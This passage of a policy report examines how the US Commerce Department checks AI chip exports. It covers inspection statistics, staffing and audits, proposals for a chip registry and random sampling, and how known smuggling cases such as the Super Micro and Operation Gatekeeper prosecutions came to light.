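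The public evidence for 2025 and 2026 is limited and not encouraging. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added five more parties in China to the Unverified List in April 2025 (*Revisions to the Unverified List*, 2025). Its annual report does not give a separate number of checks in China. In a June 2026 audit of checks in China and Hong Kong, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded that BIS "has not taken adequate action" to enforce export controls there, so Chinese obstruction cannot fully explain the weak enforcement. The office published the full report with redactions.

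BIS now has more to check in China. A July 2026 congressional hearing brought the first official confirmation that Nvidia had begun shipping H200 chips there, according to Legis1, a service that covers Congress.

### How many checks, and by whom

The number of checks barely changed for years and then rose by more than half.

| Period | Checks completed | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years 2013–2017 | 985 to 1,089 a year | Not given |
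| 2022 | Over 1,100 | Over 50 |
| 2023 | Over 1,500 | Over 60 |
| 2024 | Over 1,440 | 60 |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 1,840 | 73 |

The 2022 figure comes from Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023), and the 2024 figure from the law firm Troutman (2025). Kurland (2024) told a Senate committee that the "overwhelming majority" of checks in 2023 targeted Russian and Iranian evasion through third countries, so that year's record is weak evidence of how closely BIS was watching AI chips.

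BIS does not appear to publish any count of checks on AI chips or data centers. Its annual report combines checks on all controlled goods, so nobody outside the government can tell how many data centers officers visited in 2025. A 2025 law may help a little. According to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, it requires Commerce to report to Congress each year on licenses and end-use checks for certain blacklisted parties in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. But those figures would not cover an unlisted data center in Malaysia.

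Very few people make the visits. At the time of the 2020 audit, BIS had export control officers in Dubai, Beijing, Hong Kong, Frankfurt, New Delhi and Singapore. Each also covered surrounding countries, so the one in Singapore presumably covered Malaysia. A second post in Frankfurt, for Russia and Ukraine, was vacant. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 officers and an analyst in ten places, three of which it had added in 2022. It used money from a Ukraine spending bill to hire two more officers, one for Finland.

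BIS still had only 12 officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If that number held all year, each averaged about 135 visits in fiscal year 2025, more than two a week, often in several countries. They also had to train exporters and work with foreign governments.

The number has since grown quickly. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Jeffrey Kessler (2026), who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. He seems to have meant export control officers, since the budget request would add 40 of them, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. BIS's total budget was $235 million in fiscal year 2026, and it requested $450 million for 2027. Enforcement received $87 million in 2025, according to Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, and $122 million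 in 2026. BIS requested $301 million for enforcement in 2027.

At the 2025 pace, 65 officers could make almost 9,000 visits a year. But the specialists would have to find nearly five times as many shipments worth checking, and they still do much of that work by hand. Without better ways to choose targets, many of the extra visits could go to buyers that nobody had much reason to suspect.

### Why the share of bad results is not a diversion rate

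BIS's annual report does not give the share of unfavorable results. The Russia and Belarus audit does, for the checks it covered.

| Fiscal year | Checks | Unfavorable | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 174 | 2 (1 percent) | 29 (17 percent) |
| 2023 | 502 | 36 (7 percent) | 65 (13 percent) |
| Both years | 676 | 38 (6 percent) | 94 (14 percent) |

In its reply to the auditors, BIS said that almost 20 percent of these checks were "non-favorable" and argued that this showed the checks were effective. The figure is correct, but more than two-thirds of those results were unverified, meaning that the officer could not complete the check. That is useful to know before BIS approves another sale, but it does not prove that the goods went to Russia.

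The share of checks with unfavorable results is not a reliable estimate of the diversion rate for all exports, because specialists choose targets that look suspicious. Suppose that exporters send one server to each of 1,000 foreign buyers, and BIS visits the 100 most suspicious buyers and finds that 20 have diverted their servers. The unfavorable share is 20 percent, regardless of what happened to the other 900 servers. If nine of those were diverted, the true diversion rate is 2.9 percent. If smugglers have learned to avoid the warning signs and diverted 270 of them, the true rate is 29 percent.

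For the same reason, a rising share could mean more diversion or better choice of targets. The increase from 1 percent in 2022 to 7 percent in 2023 may simply mean that specialists were getting better at recognizing how goods reached Russia. Programs are also hard to compare. Slightly under a third of the State Department's checks on arms exports had unfavorable results in fiscal year 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, but that department chooses its own targets and has its own criteria for an unfavorable result.

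### What the auditors found

GAO complained in 2004 that officers gave favorable ratings without seeing the goods. The later audits focused more on how BIS chose its targets and kept its records, and they found much the same problems six years apart.

In 2020, Commerce OIG reported that each specialist selected shipments in their own way and that BIS could not tell whether the checks matched its priorities. The case system listed 1,440 of 3,106 checks as opened and closed on the same day, probably because staff often created the record after the visit. Results from two Sentinel trips took 463 days to reach the system. Another 27 checks had results but no final rating, including two on exports from 2010 and 2011. The government generally has five years to bring a case, so delays like these can let a violator escape.

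The same audit found that in fiscal years 2015 to 2017, BIS carried out none of the on-site reviews that validated end users must accept. Data centers can now join the program, but the right to inspect them will be worth little if BIS again fails to use it.

BIS accepted all three of the 2020 recommendations and wrote new guides for its staff. When the auditors returned, they found the guides mostly explained how to enter data and did not help specialists choose risky shipments. One specialist looked at exports from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. Most did not say they used BIS's targeting guidelines, and one was not familiar with them. Of the 157 checks the auditors examined closely, 111 lacked supporting evidence in the case system. For seven, staff could not find any supporting documents, not even the trip report.

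BIS agreed with four of the six recommendations in the May 2026 audit. It declined to study the cost of automation because it was already working on automated tools as far as funding allowed, and the auditors accepted this. The more serious disagreement was about how many checks are enough. The auditors criticized BIS for checking less than 1 percent of exported items and wanted it to determine how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS answered that a target would encourage officers to rush, and that most American exports, such as crops, were either outside its authority or not worth checking.

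BIS is right about the 1 percent figure, which compares visits with a huge number of harmless shipments, but it still needs some idea of how many checks would be enough, as the auditors say. It already sets annual targets for the number of checks, so it can hardly object to targets in principle, and it is asking Congress to pay for 40 more officers. GAO found a similar weakness in June 2025, when it reported that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and estimated its staffing needs one budget at a time.

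These audits do not show how well BIS checks AI servers today. Their detailed findings concern Russia and Belarus in 2022 and 2023, when new sanctions had greatly increased the workload, and BIS has since promised changes. But the audits describe the general system for choosing and recording checks, and there is no public sign that BIS has a separate system for AI chips.

### More officers, less advice

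Some export control specialists worry that BIS is adding enforcement staff while giving exporters less help. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap* (Center for Strategic and International Studies), argues that Commerce is engaging less with industry and proposes ways to keep the burden on companies manageable. A law firm's commentary on the budget request, Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, makes the same complaint in its title.

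The staffing figures give this some support. Between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, the enforcement side of BIS grew by 76 positions to 247, while the licensing side grew by one to 218, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). The 2027 request would add 38 engineers and other experts to the licensing side, but Kessler described their job as supporting enforcement.

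BIS still advises exporters. It answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, about 15 percent more than the year before, and it published guidance on AI chip diversion in May 2025. The increase in inquiries could mean that BIS has become more helpful, that its rules have become harder to follow, or both.

Less guidance could also make the visits less useful, because exporters that misread the reporting rules won't send BIS the serial numbers its officers need.

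## How much diversion a limited number of inspections can detect

BIS visits buyers that look suspicious, so nobody can use its results to estimate how many machines are missing overall. If inspectors instead chose chips at random from a complete list, a few hundred checks would probably detect the diversion of even 1 percent of a million chips. But BIS has no such list, and inspectors may not notice a missing machine if something else stands in its place.

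### The formula for random inspection

Suppose exporters have sent N machines abroad, buyers have diverted d of them, and inspectors choose n at random and look for each one. The probability that they find at least one missing is:

P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n machines out of N, and C(N − d, n) is the number of ways to choose n machines that are all still in place. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that the inspectors miss every diverted machine. When N is large, taking one machine out of the pool barely changes the odds for the next, so a simpler version works almost as well:

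P ≈ 1 − (1 − d/N)^n

If buyers have diverted 5 percent of the machines, each inspection has a 95 percent chance of finding the machine in place. The chance of that happening 20 times in a row is 0.95^20, or 36 percent, so 20 inspections find at least one missing machine with a probability of 64 percent. It takes 59 inspections to reach 95 percent. (With only 100 machines in total, the exact formula gives 68 percent for 20 inspections.)

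| Share diverted | Inspections for a 90 percent chance | Inspections for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 22 | 29 |
| 5 percent | 45 | 59 |
| 1 percent | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 23,025 | 29,956 |

The number of inspections needed depends on the share of machines diverted and hardly at all on the total, so 59 would be enough for ten thousand machines or ten million. A random sample also gives an estimate of the diversion rate. If inspectors looked for 500 randomly chosen machines and found 10 missing, the true share missing would probably be between 1 and 4 percent.

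### What an inspector can miss

These figures hold only if an inspector always recognizes a missing machine. If inspectors recognize one only half the time, 20 inspections have about a 40 percent chance of detecting diversion, and it takes 119 to reach 95 percent.

Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that each miss is independent of the others. Suppose that one network diverted all the machines and uses a single method of deception, which is equally likely to fool every inspector or none. Twenty inspections would then have only a 32 percent chance of catching the network. More inspections can make up for occasional carelessness, but they could not raise that chance above 50 percent, because the inspectors would all share the same weakness.

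Nobody has published a recognition rate for server inspections. The nearest evidence is GAO's 2004 finding that agents had rated some checks favorable without seeing the goods.

Better on-site methods would help inspectors detect diversion. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the records, look for tampered labels and check that the equipment works. Prosecutors have accused smugglers of showing inspectors dummy servers. Labels are easy to move, but each advanced AI chip also contains a unique cryptographic key, so inspectors can verify the identity of a chip that is switched on by sending it a coded challenge and checking the response. This takes longer than checking serial numbers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen and the cryptographic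 test as confirmation. Neither method would reveal whether someone is using the chips remotely.

### Concentration, timing and notice

The missing servers may all come from a few sites, which random inspections would probably miss. Suppose 1,000 data centers hold controlled servers and officers visit ten of them a year at random. If 50 of the data centers diverted servers, the officers have a 40 percent chance of visiting at least one of those 50 in a year. If all the missing servers came from two large data centers, the chance is 2 percent. At this rate of inspection, any one diverting site has about a 5 percent chance of a visit in five years.

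Inspectors could reduce this problem by picking individual machines at random instead of sites, since a data center that should have 5,000 servers would then be picked 50 times as often as one that should have 100. But they would need a list of machines to pick from.

Poor recognition of hidden chips also increases the number of inspections needed by a larger factor when the chips are concentrated in large groups. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) gives the number of inspections a year needed for a 95 percent chance of finding a hidden group of chips within two years. If a large training run is spread over many groups of 16 chips, halving the success rate of each visit doubles the number, from 24,112 to 48,224. If the groups have 2,048 chips each, the number rises more than fourfold, from 329 to 1,525. These figures are consistent with there being only one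 group to find, so that inspectors who overlook it have to visit all the candidate sites again.

A server can also be in place on the day of the visit and be diverted a week later. If visits and diversions both happen at random times over the same period, about half of the diverted machines will still be there when an inspector comes, which has the same effect as overlooking half of them. A buyer who expects only one visit can wait until it is over and then divert the machine. If each machine goes back into the pool after an inspection, the buyer cannot rely on this, because the same machine could be selected again a month later.

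Advance notice gives a buyer time to prepare for an inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has long dealt with this problem. Its safeguards glossary lists concealment methods that could also work with servers, including borrowing material from another site during an inspection, replacing missing material with dummies and obstructing access.

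Advance notice does the most harm if it reveals exactly what the inspector will examine. Aobdia and Petacchi found in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?* that partners at the largest US accounting firms could predict which of their audits the firm would review, and that their teams concentrated effort on those audits. BIS has to arrange its visits abroad in advance, but an officer could announce the date and keep the serial numbers to be checked secret until arrival.

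### Proposals for a chip registry

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed random checks in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). BIS would keep a registry of exported AI chips and their owners and draw serial numbers from it every two weeks. The owner of each selected chip would have to mail it to a US commercial office by a deadline too short for the owner to fetch it from China. Staff there would scan the chip, look for tampering, check where the package came from and send the chip back within a day or two.

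The plan is designed to detect the loss of 10,000 chips, about enough for a large AI cluster, from an estimated stock of 1 million. Detecting a loss of that size with 90 percent confidence takes 229 inspections, or about 460 a year if BIS repeats the check every six months. If the stock grew to 10 million, 10,000 chips would be 0.1 percent of it instead of 1 percent, and BIS would need about 4,600 inspections a year.

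CNAS estimated that an inspection program would cost about $11 million a year. Nearly all of that is fixed, including $9.9 million for 33 staff, 30 of them in offices around the world. Each inspection adds about $200 for shipping and staff time. With fixed costs included, the average cost per inspection would be about $22,000 if BIS made 500 a year and $2,400 if it made 5,000. A pilot that used some of BIS's existing visits could cost less than $1 million.

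This result depends heavily on the choice of 10,000 chips as the amount of diversion to detect. CNAS also wrote that smuggling should ideally stay at tens or hundreds of chips a year. Detecting the loss of 100 chips from a million within six months, with the same confidence, would take about 46,000 inspections a year, but the plan has capacity for only 30,000.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, wrote in *AI Chip Smuggling into China* that exporters would give the registry each chip's model and serial number, its end user and the facility meant to house it. The registry was modeled on the post-shipment report under § 743.2, which IAPS described as no longer in use, although it remains in the EAR. Unlike that report, the registry would also cover reexports and transfers. IAPS estimated that each exporting company would need about one full-time employee for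 the work. It also warned that without inspections, resellers would have little reason to report honestly.

An outdated registry would produce false alarms. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at a US supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults. At that rate, if the registry were a year out of date, a sample of 229 would include about one chip that its owner had replaced because of a fault. If smugglers had taken 1 percent of the stock, the sample would also include two or three diverted chips, and the total would be few enough for investigators to handle. CNAS had guessed from older hardware that about 5 percent of chips fail each year, which would have put about 11 faulty chips in the sample.

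Researchers disagree about how well mailing chips in for inspection works. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and suggest starting in a few high-risk countries, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, with a deadline of 24 to 48 hours. CSET considers it less robust than remote location checks. Mailing has an advantage over a visit because an owner cannot mail a chip it no longer has, and a shell company that has closed will not reply. But US embassies and commercial offices would need secure storage and staff who could recognize fake chips.

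### Private auditors

Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that importers of certain goods hire private inspectors accredited by BIS. About 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting within six months the diversion of any one chip picked at random. The inspections would cost an estimated $2.5 million a year, or about $3,000 each.

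This goal is far more demanding than finding one of 10,000 missing chips, and so few visits can achieve it only if most chips are at large sites. If all sites were the same size and auditors chose among them at random, there could be only about 140 sites, with some 7,000 chips each, for the goal to be achievable. Auditors would also have to notice a single missing chip among those 7,000, but the plan is for them to count the servers and look closely at only a few. The estimate is more convincing for the loss of whole servers than for chips removed from their cases.

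Auditors may also be lenient with the companies that pay them. Short, Toffel and Hugill analyzed nearly 17,000 supplier audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit or when they had audited the same factory before. Under the export plan, importers would hire the auditors. BIS would approve the audit plans and could penalize firms that failed to carry them out, but it would need staff to check the auditors' work.

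Grunewald co-wrote all four of these proposals, so the similarity between their estimates is not independent confirmation.

### How nuclear inspectors use sampling

The IAEA has used this kind of sampling for decades. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist 2017), a Los Alamos National Laboratory training course, gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA wants to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a country might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For this kind of fuel, that is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, or 15 assemblies. To have a 50 percent chance of detecting the loss, inspectors measure five of the 100 assemblies. The IAEA aims for 90 percent when the material is plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a country could turn into a weapon sooner.

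The target of 10,000 chips serves the same purpose as the IAEA's significant quantity, but it is based on a looser judgment about how many chips an AI developer needs. Deadlines for detecting diversion are also harder to set for chips. The IAEA can plan inspections around its estimates of how long it takes to turn nuclear material into weapon parts, which are 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. A smuggled server is ready to use when it arrives, so if a program takes six months to detect a loss, the new owner gets months of computing.

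IAEA inspectors use different measurements to detect items that are empty and items that are missing only part of their material. Chip inspectors would similarly need to distinguish missing servers from servers with missing chips.

Random draws from a registry would not find chips that nobody had registered. Nuclear safeguards have had a similar limit. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities that the IAEA failed to notice through those safeguards. The IAEA also has treaty rights to inspect declared sites, while BIS has to ask for access.

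Sampling could in principle cover how buyers use chips as well as where they keep them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally record traces of the models they are training, which inspectors could examine. With 10 million chips worldwide, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year for a 90 percent chance of detecting a forbidden training run of roughly 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. Shavit guesses that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so the work would take about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the IAEA's 280 in 2021. The scheme would also require new built-in software on the chips.

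### When diversion stops paying

An inspection program can probably catch someone and still pose little risk to a particular smuggler. If inspectors checked 229 randomly chosen chips out of a million every six months, a network that had diverted 10,000 chips would have a 90 percent chance of being detected within six months. A smuggler who had diverted 100 would have a 2.3 percent chance, or about 4.5 percent over a year.

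Whether such a risk deters the smuggler depends on the stakes. Let G be the gain if nobody detects the diversion, L the loss if the authorities catch the smuggler, and p the probability that they do. The expected profit is (1 − p)G − pL. Diversion does not pay when that is below zero, which means:

p > G / (G + L)

If the gain G is 5 and the loss L is 95, the threshold is 5 percent. The formula measures gains and losses against what the smuggler could earn lawfully, and it assumes the smuggler is indifferent to risk. People who fear prison may give up smuggling at a lower probability of being caught.

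In this formula, p is the probability that a diversion is inspected, recognized and penalized. Suppose a site has a 5 percent chance of a visit in five years, the inspector recognizes the diversion half the time, and half of those findings lead to a penalty. Then p is 1.25 percent, and the loss would have to be more than 79 times the gain.

Shell companies make deterrence harder by keeping L small, since the owners of a blacklisted company can register another. If L falls from 95 to 5 while G stays at 5, the threshold rises from 5 percent to 50 percent. If L is zero, only certain detection removes the expected profit. The gains can be large. CNAS (2025) cites a reported order worth $120 million for servers with 2,400 H100 chips. If a smuggler made $12 million on such an order and stood to lose the same amount, the chance of a penalty would have to exceed 50 percent to deter the smuggler.

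A smuggler could also divide 10,000 chips among ten shell companies. Random inspections would still have a 90 percent chance of exposing at least one of them within six months, but only about a 20 percent chance of exposing any particular one. The companies that weren't exposed could continue operating unless investigators connected them to one that was.

Penalties deter more when they fall on companies that cannot disappear. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes recording every holder of an advanced chip and holding the most recent one responsible for any diversion. That would encourage honest companies to get a signature from the next buyer, but a smuggler could arrange for the last recorded holder to be a shell company. Leaving some responsibility with the original seller would help. Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under current law, chipmakers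 and server builders are liable for what happens after a resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert the chips.

Mathematicians study this contest as an inspection game. If BIS never inspected, smugglers would divert freely. If smugglers never diverted, BIS would be tempted to save money by stopping its inspections, and diversion would become profitable again. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes a solution called leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. If that strategy puts the probability of a penalty above the threshold, a smuggler who believes the announcement does better by obeying the law. BIS could do this by publishing the share of chips it will inspect each year while keeping secret which ones it will choose.

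*Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a critical time to the game, after which detection comes too late to serve the agreement's purpose. A penalty three years after a diversion might still deter the next smuggler, but by then the buyer would have used the chips for years.

### Which numbers are measured

The most important unknown is the share of chips diverted. In a June 2025 press release, CNAS announced an estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were diverted in 2024. The estimate comes from a probabilistic model based on public evidence.

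| Input | Public figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| BIS visits after delivery | 1,786 in fiscal year 2025, for all goods | Count |
| Chips replaced because of faults | 0.45 percent a year | Measured at one center |
| Controlled AI chips exported | 1 million in 2023 | Estimate |
| Chips smuggled to China in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Model |
| Chips one inspector can check in a year | 1,000 | Guess |
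| Cost of random inspections | $2.5 million to $12 million a year | Estimates for programs that do not exist |
| Chance that an inspector recognizes a missing machine | None | Guess |
| Smuggler's gain and loss | Values of some reported orders | Mostly guesses |

If the higher smuggling estimates are right, BIS would not need many random inspections to confirm that chips are being diverted. If 3 percent of chips were missing, 100 random inspections would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, provided that BIS had a complete list of the chips and inspectors could tell when one was missing. BIS already makes many more than 100 visits each year, but it does not select them at random.

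BIS could measure the recognition rate by asking a cooperative data center to remove or swap some servers before a visit, without telling the officer, and counting how often officers notice. This would not require catching any smugglers. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, a paper by researchers from the IAEA and US laboratories, takes a step in this direction for nuclear inspections by using a simulation to estimate the detection probabilities that typical inspections achieve.

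## How known diversions of AI chips were discovered

None of the AI chip diversion cases made public in 2025 and 2026 is known to have started with an exporter's post-shipment report. In two cases, US officials visited the supposed buyer or tried to find it, but it is unclear whether a visit first exposed either scheme. More of the publicly known leads came from informants and from sellers who became suspicious.

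| Case | Goods | Route to China | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore fraud case | Servers in deals worth $390 million | Singapore and Malaysia; final destination unclear | Charges against three men, February 2025 |
| ALX Solutions | AI chips, including one order for $28.4 million | Singapore and Malaysia | Charges against two people, August 2025 |
| Florida | 400 A100 chips delivered, later shipments stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | Charges against four people, November 2025 |
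| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Singapore, Malaysia and Canada | Guilty pleas by one man and his company; charges against two other men |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them allegedly diverted | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Charges against three men, March 2026; one guilty plea |
| Thailand attempt | Chips worth millions of dollars | Thailand | Charges against three people, March 2026 |
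| Taiwan | High-end AI servers | Unclear | Charges against nine people, August 2026 |
| California | $300 million of AI servers | Unclear | Charges against one man, around the start of October 2026 |

Prosecutors still have to prove the accusations in an indictment or complaint, while a guilty plea is an admission. At least two men had pleaded guilty by October 2026: Alan Hao Hsu, along with his company, in the Gatekeeper case and Ting-Wei Sun in the Super Micro case.

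The American cases mostly involve evading the license requirement rather than misusing a license. The chips needed a license for China, and the defendants are not known to have had one. The paperwork named places such as Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Canada, for which AI chips needed no license at the time. All four are in Computer Tier 1, so even an exporter that believed the paperwork would not have had to file a post-shipment report. The Florida case involved A100s, an older Nvidia model. These would not have required a report even if shipped directly to China, because a server with eight of them reaches about 47 WT, which is below the reporting threshold.

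### When the seller grew suspicious

Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds AI servers, had doubts about one customer roughly ten months before BIS asked it to stop shipping. The customer, called Company-1 in the indictment, spent nearly $100 million with Super Micro in the quarter ending June 2024 and was at one point its 11th most profitable customer. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company behind Thailand's national AI effort. As of that May report, US authorities had not publicly accused OBON of wrongdoing.

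According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that three men arranged the orders for buyers in China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Sun, an outside contractor. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to Company-1 and allegedly on to China. Prosecutors put a figure on the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million of servers went to China.

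Super Micro's compliance team had already paused shipments and begun an audit in October 2024 because Company-1's orders had grown so fast. The team imposed another hold in April 2025 but quickly lifted it, and the $510 million of servers followed within weeks. It ordered another review that summer.

The indictment suggests that these efforts failed because one of the company's founders was helping the customer that its compliance team was investigating. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the charges, describes how Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data center space.

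Import records reviewed by Bloomberg fit the timeline. OBON's imports under the trade code for AI servers fell steeply around the October 2024 pause, recovered in 2025 and rose sharply that April and May. The AI Diffusion Rule was then about to require licenses for chips bound for Thailand, so even an honest buyer would have had a reason to hurry. But anyone who compared these imports with OBON's known data center space could have asked where it was putting the servers.

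Super Micro's auditors carried out an inspection in August 2025. The Commerce Department did a post-shipment verification later, in December 2025 according to the summary of the charges. Prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared for both visits by setting out non-working replicas in place of servers that were already in China.

The result of the Commerce visit is not public. The Justice Department describes the replicas as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether the officers recognized them as fakes. This gap matters because the case is the closest thing to a public test of whether inspectors can recognize a fake server.

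BIS must already have been suspicious before the visit. About four months before it, and several days after the August audit, BIS had asked Super Micro to hold all shipments to Company-1. The audit may have prompted that request, or investigators may already have been watching the customer. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing for the Commerce inspection. If agents already had the footage, they may have used the visit to collect evidence of deception rather than to check whether servers were missing.

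Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. Three of the four counts were conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the fourth was obstruction of justice and that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027.

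Sun's plea makes the overall account more credible, but it does not prove the case against Liaw, who denies the charges. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chang had not appeared in court by October, although Bloomberg had reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

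The audits still had some value. Super Micro noticed the most obvious warning sign, a little-known customer buying far more than expected, before BIS was publicly known to have acted. Requiring sellers to tell BIS whenever they put a customer on hold would make it harder for insiders to hide such warnings.

A seller's doubts may also have stopped a smaller scheme before anything shipped. In March 2026, prosecutors accused three people of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company for shipment to China through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. An Nvidia spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company's "diligence efforts have led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers" and referred to this case. Nvidia has an interest in making this claim, but it is plausible because a seller can question an unusual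 order before shipping it.

### When somebody talked

In Operation Gatekeeper, agents learned of one shipment from the logistics company handling it. The investigation led Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, to plead guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. They were part of a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million of the scheme's money came from China.

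The most detailed account is an affidavit by Tyler Fox, a BIS special agent, supporting a separate charge against Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Chinese IT company. In *Criminal Complaint*, Fox (2025) describes a May 10, 2025, interview with a representative of the logistics company, who told agents that 14 pallets were waiting in a New Jersey warehouse and another 26 were on their way. The representative also gave agents photographs of Nvidia products from an earlier inspection.

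Two days later, an undercover agent visited the warehouse and watched workers cover Nvidia's labels with those of a company that apparently did not exist. BIS detained equipment worth about $30.3 million, including 91 boards with eight H200s each, or 728 chips. People who believed the agent had stolen the goods then paid $1 million to get them back, and their messages about the plan became evidence against Yuan.

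The logistics company's information led agents to the goods, but they were already investigating the network when they spoke to the company. It is unclear what first drew their attention.

Export declarations helped later, when agents searched the Automated Export System for filings by a New York shipping company they already suspected. They found a run of suspicious filings that began on March 12. These described the cargo as adapters, left the ECCN blank, claimed that no license was necessary and gave an air freight facility near Toronto's airport as the destination. By the time of the search, the government had held some of these declarations for about two months. An automated search for blank ECCNs would probably have produced too many false alarms, because exporters of ordinary goods can also leave the field empty.

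An end-use check abroad would have been little help with these shipments, because BIS would not normally send an officer to inspect adapters in Canada. The supposed American exporter was easier to check. Agents who went to its Colorado address found a shared office where nobody had heard of the company.

The Singapore case also began with a tip, which the country's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said was anonymous. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived suppliers about who would use the servers. Shanmugam said the following month that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, to companies in Singapore that then sent them to Malaysia. Singapore does not generally enforce US export controls, but lying to a supplier can be a crime there. A buyer's written statement about the end user can therefore help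 prosecutors even if it did not stop the sale.

Investigators in Taiwan have also charged nine people over exports of AI servers to mainland China, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). One of the nine worked for Nvidia and two for Super Micro. It is unclear how the investigators discovered the exports, but the charges are another reason not to rely entirely on sellers to police their customers.

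### The visit that found no customer

The clearest known example of an end-use check contributing to an AI chip prosecution is the case of ALX Solutions, a small California company. According to Reuters' account of the August 2025 complaint, a $28.4 million invoice from 2023 named a customer in Singapore as the recipient of servers with H100 chips. A US export control officer in Singapore could not confirm that the servers had arrived, and no such company existed at the address.

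A visit is well suited to exposing a front company like this one, but it is unclear from the complaint whether the visit started the investigation or followed other leads. Either way, about two years passed between the invoice and the arrests, and prosecutors allege that the exports continued until July 2025.

The payments to ALX also suggested diversion. According to Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, ALX received money from companies in Hong Kong and China instead of from the companies that accepted the shipments, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. Agents who searched the office and the defendants' phones found messages about sending chips through Malaysia to avoid the controls. A post-shipment report would not have shown BIS where the money came from.

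The Florida case also involved a front company, this one in the United States. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people who allegedly used a company called Janford Realtor, which authorities said had never taken part in a real estate deal. According to Fortune (2025), the group sent 400 A100s to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two later shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 separate H200s. Investigators therefore seem to have kept the more powerful chips from reaching China, but how they found the group is not public.

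Even less is known about the largest of the other American cases. Constantin reports that prosecutors charged a California man around the start of October 2026 with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

### Covert trackers

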